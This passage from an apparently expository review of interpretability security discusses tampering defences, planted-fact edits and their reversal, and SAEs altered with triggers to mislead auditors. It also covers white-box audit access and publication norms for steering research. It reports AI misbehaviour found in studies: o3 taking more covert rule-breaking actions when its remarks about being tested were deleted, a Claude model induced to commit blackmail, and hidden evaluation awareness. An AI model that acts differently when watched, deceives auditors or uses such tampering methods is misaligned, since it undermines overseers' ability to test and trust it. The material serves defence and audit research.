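In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack that used little training and few harmful examples. One defence, Booster, lowered Qwen3 8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But against the full-strength version of the same kind of attack, every model scored at least 0.82, whichever defence it had and however the team had tuned it. A developer who tested only against the weak attack would have thought the problem nearly solved.

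TAR's training lowers the average harm across the attacks that the developer simulates, but its formula doesn't reward resistance to any other attack. Attackers can also study the finished model for as long as they like after its release, and they need only one method that works. The developer can't patch copies that are already on other people's computers.

This probably explains a gap that Hossain and colleagues cite from a review by Stephen Casper and others. Papers on new defences often report that a safeguard survived thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. When other researchers attacked similar defences, the best survived several hundred steps. People tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when they built a defence, so the gap can arise without dishonesty. A developer could test a defence better by keeping some kinds of attack out of the design process,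 much as a held-out detector is kept out of training, and by letting outsiders choose others. Passing would still show only that the safeguard resisted the attacks someone tried.

### Leaving dangerous material out

All these methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep people from reaching it. A developer can instead remove the relevant text from the training data, so that the model learns much less that an attacker could recover. Unlearning, which starts from a trained model, often only blocks access to the knowledge, as the cybersecurity tests described earlier showed.

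In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without text relevant to biological threats. The filtered models resisted later retraining on such text far better than models whose safeguards were added after training. But the filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering therefore offers less protection when a model can search the web or read a user's documents.

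Filtering makes most sense for harmful knowledge that is specialised, easy to recognise and unnecessary for the model's other work. It is harder to apply to hacking, because a programming assistant needs much of the same knowledge to fix security flaws. It does nothing about planted falsehoods or hidden triggers, and it comes too late for models already released. Hossain and colleagues tested only refusal defences, so their poor results don't show how filtering would perform against the same nine attacks.

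### Finding a planted fact

Early edit detectors used differences in a model's activations and output probabilities to tell edited facts from unedited ones. In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues point out that such a detector needs a list of suspect facts to check. Someone who has downloaded a model with one false fact in it has no such list. The detectors are also less reliable for some editing methods when the facts differ from those they were trained on.

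Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, therefore worked from the edited weights alone. They made hundreds of edits, then retrained another part of the model to output the planted answer when given the edited block of weights. On new edits, this method recovered the planted answer 99% of the time for GPT2-XL, 96% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Accuracy for Qwen was 87% on kinds of fact missing from the training examples. In the earlier example, where an edit moved a company's headquarters from Lyon to Turin, the method would recover "Turin" but not the company, which would still narrow the search a great deal.

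To undo an edit, the team split the edited block of weights W' into a sum of simple patterns, in order of strength:

W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of a pattern, and each u and v is a list of numbers that defines it. A planted fact has to overpower what the model learned before, so it tends to show up among the strongest patterns. The repair consists of deleting the first few terms. It needs no training, no copy of the original model and no knowledge of the edit. These are the best results over the settings tried, for models with one edit each:

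| Model | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Copies of Llama 3 repaired by deleting the strongest patterns in a block of weights did about as well as unrepaired copies on six standard tests. The method worked worst on Qwen, one of the two newer models. The right number of patterns to delete also varied between models. Deleting one restored 87% of answers in GPT2-XL but only 5% in Llama 3, so an investigator would have to practise on their own edits before trusting the repair on a suspect file.

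### What the repairs reveal about edits

Later work suggests that these edits mostly suppress the old fact rather than erase it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single set of weights that many unrelated edits depend on. They trained one mask, a list of which edited weights to keep and which to set to zero, on thousands of edits. The mask zeroed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the layer it acted on. On edits not used in training, it made the model prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and editing method.

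If one mask can undo edits about both radium and football, the edits must share some mechanism. Holmov and colleagues traced it to later parts of the model, where too much attention to the edited signal suppresses the old answer. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%. Developers might one day use this to make a model harder to edit. But the finding concerns only two closely related editing methods, and an attacker with the weights could presumably use another method or edit a different part of the model.

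Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered the original answers from edited models without changing the weights. They trained a short prefix, a string of numbers placed in front of the question, on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. With this prefix, the edited model's first choice matched the original model's 80% of the time across three models and five editing methods, compared with 49% for a prefix made of ordinary text. Prefixes trained on one editing method also worked on others, with match rates of 78% to 83% in Llama 3 8B, so the technique may help defenders who don't know how an attacker made an edit.

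The prefix has two drawbacks as a way of catching tampering. The stronger version needs the original model during training, and an auditor who has a trusted original can instead compare its answers with the suspect model's. The prefix also changes the answers of unedited models. On average, it raised the share of facts they got right from 36% to 55%. So a different answer with the prefix doesn't by itself show that someone planted the first one.

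These repair methods can also be misused. Developers sometimes edit a model to remove a person's private details, and reversing that edit could recover them. Baser and colleagues warn against using their method to extract sensitive information. A general repair can also remove legitimate updates along with the planted fact. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses this by shrinking only the parts of the strongest patterns that matter for chosen facts, so that other edits survive. The method doesn't require the original model, but someone must already have confirmed which facts were edited, so the lack of a list of edits is still a problem.

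In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues also suggest preventing unauthorised edits with a private key. Any edit made without the key would wreck the model's general abilities. They concede that this may be hard to build. SEAM is a similar defence against harmful training that doesn't use a key. It failed against an attack that involved no training, which suggests that a key-based defence might be bypassed too.

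### What a signature proves

Tampering is much easier to detect when a user wants the developer's own model, unaltered. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same string. The developer then signs the string with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature against their copy of the file. If the check succeeds, the copy is identical to the file the key's holder signed.

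This protects well against a copy that someone altered in transit or uploaded under a confusingly similar name. Unlike the other safeguards here, it works against any method of tampering, including methods nobody has invented yet.

But users can't tell from the signature how the model behaves. A publisher can sign a file after planting a trigger in it, or without knowing that an employee planted one. The uploader of the slanted news summariser described earlier could sign it under their own name, and it would pass every signature check. The original developer's signature doesn't help a user choose between adapted versions either, because honest fine-tuning and malicious editing both invalidate it.

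A record of origin is meant to fill this gap by stating which model, data and training produced the file. Youssef and colleagues want hosting sites to verify these records, and they suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits. The badge would reward honest publishers but would not expose those who hide their edits. Verification would be much more useful, but the surest method is to repeat the training and compare the results, which is expensive and requires access to the data. The same training can also produce slightly different weights on different computers, so the checker would have to decide how much difference to accept.

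Ahlers and colleagues recommend hashes, signatures and training records for SAEs too, arguing that an SAE inserted into a running model is in effect a piece of software. Signing an SAE would stop someone from swapping the file, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had trained the SAE.

### Testing the tool in place

In that case, the auditor's best chance is to compare the model's answers with and without the tool attached, as described earlier. This comparison is still untested, but the results on the tampered SAEs give a fair idea of when it would work. If an SAE added its unwanted line of code without a trigger, the comparison would almost certainly reveal it within a few programming tasks.

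Triggers that the SAE had learned badly would also be easy to notice. The altered SAEs were supposed to act only when the prompt mentioned 2024, but at the typical position they also acted on 32% of tasks that mentioned 2023 in Qwen and 50% in Llama. If each task is an independent chance to catch the fault, ten tasks that mention 2023 would expose the Qwen version 98% of the time.

The best version, in Gemma, never acted on the wrong year, so no number of tests that left out 2024 would have found it. If a share q of an auditor's prompts happens to contain the trigger, the chance that n prompts include it at least once is

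1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the trigger, the auditor needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Varying the details of the prompts improves these odds only for triggers the auditor can imagine, so it would not help find a trigger that is a random string of characters.

Ahlers and colleagues note that suitable SAEs are scarce, so an auditor may have no trusted SAE to compare with the supplied one. The test also misses tampering that changes only the feature labels, because the model still behaves as it should with the tool attached, while the auditor misinterprets its features. To catch this, an auditor could try the tool on a model with a hidden behaviour they already know about and see whether the tool finds it.

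## Who should have access and what should be published

No technical safeguard yet reliably protects weights that people have already downloaded, so preventing misuse depends heavily on two earlier decisions. Companies decide who may read and change the internals of the models they run, and researchers decide which methods to publish. Publication is harder to reverse, because a company can usually withdraw access it regrets giving, but researchers can't withdraw a method once others have read about it.

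### A steering service with restrictions

In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service for reading and steering the features of open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Bissell (2025) demonstrated it twice in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*. He first told a model to keep his email address secret, but it gave him the address as soon as he asked. After he turned up a feature for sensitive information by about 60%, it refused. He then set the software to insert an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola when a feature for drinks became active, and the user saw one continuous answer. This was only an illustration, but the same function would work for covert advertising.

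Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered what users sent and what the models answered. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features, which were the ones they most needed for studying dangerous behaviour. The company judged each request separately.

The company's post describes no test of these measures. Removing features by label is probably the weakest of them, because labels can be wrong and steering harmless features can also weaken refusals. An output filter is more likely to catch any harmful text that results. The restrictions applied only on the company's own servers. Goodfire promised in its launch post to release the SAEs behind the service within weeks, and on 10 January 2025 it announced open SAEs for two Llama models. Anyone with enough computing power could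 then steer those models without the company's filters. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* now carries a notice that the company retired the interface in February 2026.

A provider could also restrict access by user instead of by feature. Wybitul (*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, 2025) points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and proposes that only verified users receive answers that have both harmless and harmful uses. A verified auditor, for example, might be allowed to steer with deception features that are unavailable to an anonymous customer. The proposal is a conceptual framework, and it can work only where a provider runs the model.

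### The case for letting auditors inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for giving outside auditors white-box access. An auditor who can only send prompts can try a limited number of them, and may misjudge which part of a prompt caused an answer. An auditor with access to weights and activations can also attack the model more strongly, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it to see what its safety training hides. The paper also recommends showing auditors how the company trained and deployed the model, including its code, data and internal test results.

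Evaluation awareness has strengthened this argument. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. Deleting the model's remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with only ordinary customer access couldn't have run this test, because customers can't edit a model's reasoning. Using internal tools, Anthropic found unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

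Apollo Research wants auditors to receive, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, the ability to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company steers its model to make it less likely to suspect a test, outside auditors should be able to do the same through a "steerable endpoint", which lets them steer the model without having its weights. Auditors should also get whatever other access the company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that something else works as well.

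Apollo Research tests models for the leading laboratories and would benefit from these rules, but the o3 result is a good reason to take them seriously. The steerable endpoint is the least satisfactory part, because an auditor who can apply only the company's own vector can repeat the company's experiment but not check it. Auditors should also be able to supply their own vectors, including random ones as a control, since steering sometimes works for reasons unrelated to the vector's label.

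### Theft, misuse and ways to limit them

Companies' main objection is that an outsider might steal the weights or leak them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine this worry in a report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts and describe seven risks:

- theft of the model, either by copying the weights or by training another model on its answers
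- theft of the knowledge needed to build a similar model
- manipulation of the model, for instance by planting a hidden trigger
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen passwords or access keys
- access that stays open after the audit has ended

Hurel and colleagues' clearest example of exposure is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved researchers, and the complete weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is a strong argument against sending researchers the weights, but a weaker one against white-box access in general, because an auditor can study activations on the company's own computers. They also say some of the threats are theoretical, and their examples don't all come from audits.

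It is useful to separate permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them, but someone with read access can still steal information, and an auditor with only read access can't test a feature by steering it. A company can reduce the second problem by giving the auditor a separate copy to change while customers continue to use the original. The company would still have to keep the altered copy from leaking.

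Other precautions are familiar from ordinary computer security. The company gives each auditor only the access a test requires, sets an end date for that access and assumes that someone may break in anyway. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which summarizes the case for white-box audits, suggests secure rooms, or software that lets auditors run their tools on a model's internals but not copy those internals.

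*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* develops the software approach. It proposes running the audit on hardware that protects the data being processed, giving auditors a standard interface for measurements without giving them the raw weights, and controlling how much information leaves the system. The last measure could protect the weights because they are so large. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so copying it at a limit of one gigabyte a week would take almost four years. One gigabyte could still hold 250 million four-byte probe scores, which is plenty for most audits. The limit wouldn't protect a short secret, such as a description of the model's design.

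Tight controls can also make an audit less independent. If auditors may run only tools the company has approved, they may end up using an altered SAE or a badly trained probe. A secure system should therefore let auditors bring their own tools, and the company should restrict what leaves the system more tightly than what auditors can measure inside it.

### Rules and practice in 2026

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific of the rules that these groups discuss. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies that sign it promise to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". This access includes internal components and model versions without safeguards "where appropriate", but the code doesn't define that phrase. For a company's own evaluators, the code mentions activations and other internal measurements.

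Researchers have proposed three levels of access to make such promises more precise. At the first, evaluators see only outputs and basic documentation. At the second, they can fine-tune the model and see some internal information, such as selected activations. At the third, they have full access to the weights, activations and training data. A company could then state which level an auditor had, so that readers could judge the audit accordingly.

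In May 2026, Apollo Research still described auditors' access to AI models as voluntary. It argues that poor evaluations would undermine California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and it wants governments to set a standard for access, which does not yet exist. Tinfoil (2026), a company with a commercial interest in secure computing, reports that laboratories sometimes give deeper access to the testing organisation METR and to the American and British government institutes. The depth varies and can be insufficient. A company that grants access voluntarily can also decline to renew it after an unwelcome report, which gives auditors a reason to soften their criticism.

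### Two dangers of publication

People who worry about publishing interpretability research often have one of two different dangers in mind, and a paper can pose one without the other.

| | Faster progress | Direct misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Developers build more capable AI before they can make it safe | Someone removes safeguards, plants false facts or spoils an audit |
| Who uses the research | AI developers | Anyone with access to a model's internals or an auditor's tools |
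| What is riskiest to publish | General insights into how networks learn and compute | Ready-made vectors, edits and tools for particular models |
| Further work needed | Usually a lot | Sometimes almost none |

The main published debate dates from 2022 and 2023 and is almost entirely about faster AI progress, so its arguments need some adjustment before they apply to direct misuse.

### Does interpretability favour defenders?

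Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, took the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity. If scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, the danger is certain but the vaccine may never work. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without giving an attacker anything new. Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is more like that vaccine, for several reasons:

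- A better tool helps safety immediately, because developers can act on what it finds, for example by switching off a dangerous model. Using the same finding to build a more capable model takes further work.
- Researchers can study existing models, including small ones, and don't have to create new abilities.
- They can inspect a model during training, before anyone uses it.
- Methods for one kind of network often carry over to others.
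- Developers can improve a model by trial and error without understanding it, but can hardly rule out deception that way.

He is also unsure whether defenders could use the tools quickly in an emergency, because this would require a lot of automation. General methods have more of the advantage than a close study of one phenomenon, which may have almost none. The advantage disappears when researchers understand a system well enough to improve it but don't understand why the improvement works.

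His first reason largely fails for direct misuse. An attacker can use a steering vector for refusal as soon as a defender can, since the user only has to choose the sign. Some safety research also resembles the dangerous virus more than the vaccine. In the desperation example, Anthropic's researchers found the feature worth monitoring by making a Claude model commit blackmail. Outsiders can't reuse that feature because the model is closed, but a similar paper on an open model could give them a working vector.

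### Deciding paper by paper

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, recommend deciding case by case. They favour publishing unless a paper would advance capabilities more than safety, because publishing lets researchers build on each other's work, exposes mistakes and attracts newcomers. They say riskier work should go first to a small circle of trusted people. After that, researchers can choose between a specialist forum, a public preprint and a conference, each with a wider and less safety-minded readership than the last.

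They recommend caution partly because a few papers probably account for most of the harm and most of the benefit. If one paper in a hundred were seriously harmful, there would be about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) that none of a researcher's first five papers was. Five harmless papers would therefore be almost no evidence that the sixth was safe.

Hobbhahn and Chan rate fundamental insights as the riskiest work and detection methods such as probes as fairly safe. That ranking makes sense for the risk of speeding up AI progress, but it can be reversed for the risk of direct misuse. A general theory of how networks store concepts may not immediately help an attacker, while a published probe can sometimes be used as a steering vector. Publishing a detector also lets developers train against it, which Hobbhahn and Chan call leaking the test set.

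The researchers consulted disagreed about secrecy. Neel Nanda opposed it. He thought that choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish, because most work that would cause direct harm if published is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper similarly thought it was often better to avoid work that was too risky to publish. He noted that making a network more interpretable usually makes it perform slightly worse, though model editing is among the exceptions. Nate Soares's ideal was a large community whose members share research freely with each other but not with the rest of the world.

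Nanda and Casper's advice is the most practical, because researchers can follow it without any new institution. It is less helpful for work on attacks against auditing tools, because defenders need the dangerous result to know what to defend against.

### The case that it mostly speeds up AI

Some critics think the balance is generally bad. Lucius Bushnaq, another contributor to the 2023 discussion, argued that interpretability had produced few capability gains only because it didn't yet work well. He thought researchers might have to understand a model well enough to write a comparable program by hand before they could align it, and that anyone who could do that could probably also design a much better model. James Payor added that developers tend to use each gain in understanding to build larger or more complicated systems, until nobody understands the result. A political version of the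 argument is that companies have strong reasons to use the capability gains and few to accept the oversight.

*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon, 2023) recommends working on safer topics, such as what an AI values rather than how it plans, because developers could use knowledge of how it plans to improve its planning. It also considers tools that explain a model to people safer than tools that explain it to another AI, which might use them to improve itself. Keeping to tools for people has since become harder. Anthropic's auditing now relies on a Claude-based investigator that reads the internals of Claude models.

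There was little evidence that interpretability speeds up progress. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, though they knew of two capabilities papers motivated by Anthropic's work on one mechanism in language models. Mckernon also cites DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which found a better balance between a model's size and its training data. But that finding came from comparing many models' performance, not from looking inside one, so it is weak evidence about the effects of interpretability.

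Goodfire's later use of probes to reduce hallucinations is a better example. It made a model more accurate, which improves both safety and usefulness, and it is hard to say which improved more. Defenders of publication also point out that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so a shared insight could help interpretability much more. This is plausible for ordinary papers, but it doesn't address Bushnaq's worry about a rare and fundamental discovery. The claim that most interpretability work does more for capability than for oversight remains unproven.

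### What recent steering papers say about misuse

Researchers who publish steering methods now often include a statement on dual use. In the shortest statements, they report that there is nothing to safeguard. Many authors fill in a standard conference checklist, which asks how they will safely release "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) answers that the question doesn't apply because its models and datasets were already public. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) gives the same answer because it releases only steering code.

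In an appendix to *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) call steering "inherently dual-use" and ask for safeguards, clear documentation and safety tests before release. Yet they publish their code and answer the checklist question on safeguards by saying that safeguards don't apply. This breaks no rule, because the question lists language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples, but not code that changes how an existing model behaves. The organisers should add such code to the question, since it is what a misuser would want from this kind of research.

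Other statements argue that the extra risk is small. *Genesis Steering* (2026) points out that its method requires white-box access and that its directions are simple differences between averages, a technique already known to work. It withholds the models' full answers to harmful requests. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes steering as one more way to misuse a model, alongside prompting and fine-tuning. Its more original warning is that steering with a direction that detects a concept well can accidentally push the model the opposite way from what was intended. *Steering by Influence* (2026) acknowledges dual use, recommends no safeguard and makes all its code public.

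The papers that do make recommendations vary a good deal:

- Morise suggests checking a steered model's outputs before users see them.
- *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) asks operators to run safety checks for their particular task and look for unintended changes.
- Sun and colleagues, who turn steering vectors into permanent edits, recommend varied tests, documentation and possibly access controls for edits that affect safety. They also warn that people may pass on edited models without saying where they came from.
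- *Memory Inception* (2026) goes furthest. It recommends telling users, controlling access, keeping logs and having people review sensitive cases. It releases research code but no finished service for hidden steering.
- *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits the reliability of steering, releases diagnostic code but no model weights, and reports the checks that failed.

None of these statements includes a test of the safeguard it recommends. Li and colleagues had some success with one safeguard, removing a steering vector's overlap with refusal, but they caution that it relies on a simplified picture of how refusal works. Even if it worked perfectly, it would protect only operators who want to keep a model's safeguards, because an attacker would leave the overlap in place. Output checks, logs and human review have much the same limit. They suit a company that runs a steered model in good faith,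 but someone who has downloaded the weights and code can ignore them.

### Where the sides disagree

How much a published method helps attackers depends on what they can already do. Another way to suppress refusals in open models helps very little, because known attacks already work well. This makes the argument in *Genesis Steering* convincing, but it is less convincing for a new type of attack. Before the study of tampered SAEs, someone who wanted to mislead an auditor would have had to discover that changing the decoder leaves the feature readings intact. A finished tool also saves an attacker more work than a description does, which is a good reason for *Memory Inception* not to release a service.

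Nobody seems to have measured how soon others would find an unpublished method. Steering is a crowded field, with at least nine new papers between July and November 2026, and many methods start with the same step, subtracting one average from another. Keeping a small improvement secret would probably delay others by months at most. A fundamental insight might stay secret for longer, but the researchers holding it couldn't know whether someone else already had it.

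The value of a delay also depends on whether defenders can use it. If they need 12 months to prepare for an attack that others would discover in 4, publishing at once leaves them exposed for 12 months. If the researchers tell no one, and defenders learn of the attack only when others discover it, the 12 months of exposure start 4 months later. A private warning to defenders shortens the exposure to 8 months. This favours the staged circulation that Hobbhahn and Chan propose, though a small group of recipients may leave out the people best placed to build a defence. Some defences also depend on open publication. Holmov and colleagues trained their general repair for planted facts on thousands of edits, which they could make because the editing methods were public.

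A private warning is most useful when somebody can still fix the system. A company can change a model on its own servers, and an auditor can replace a vulnerable tool. But a developer can't repair every copy of weights that people have already downloaded, however long publication is delayed. The warning can still help the developer decide whether to release the next model's weights, and publication would help people who use the current model decide whether to keep using it.
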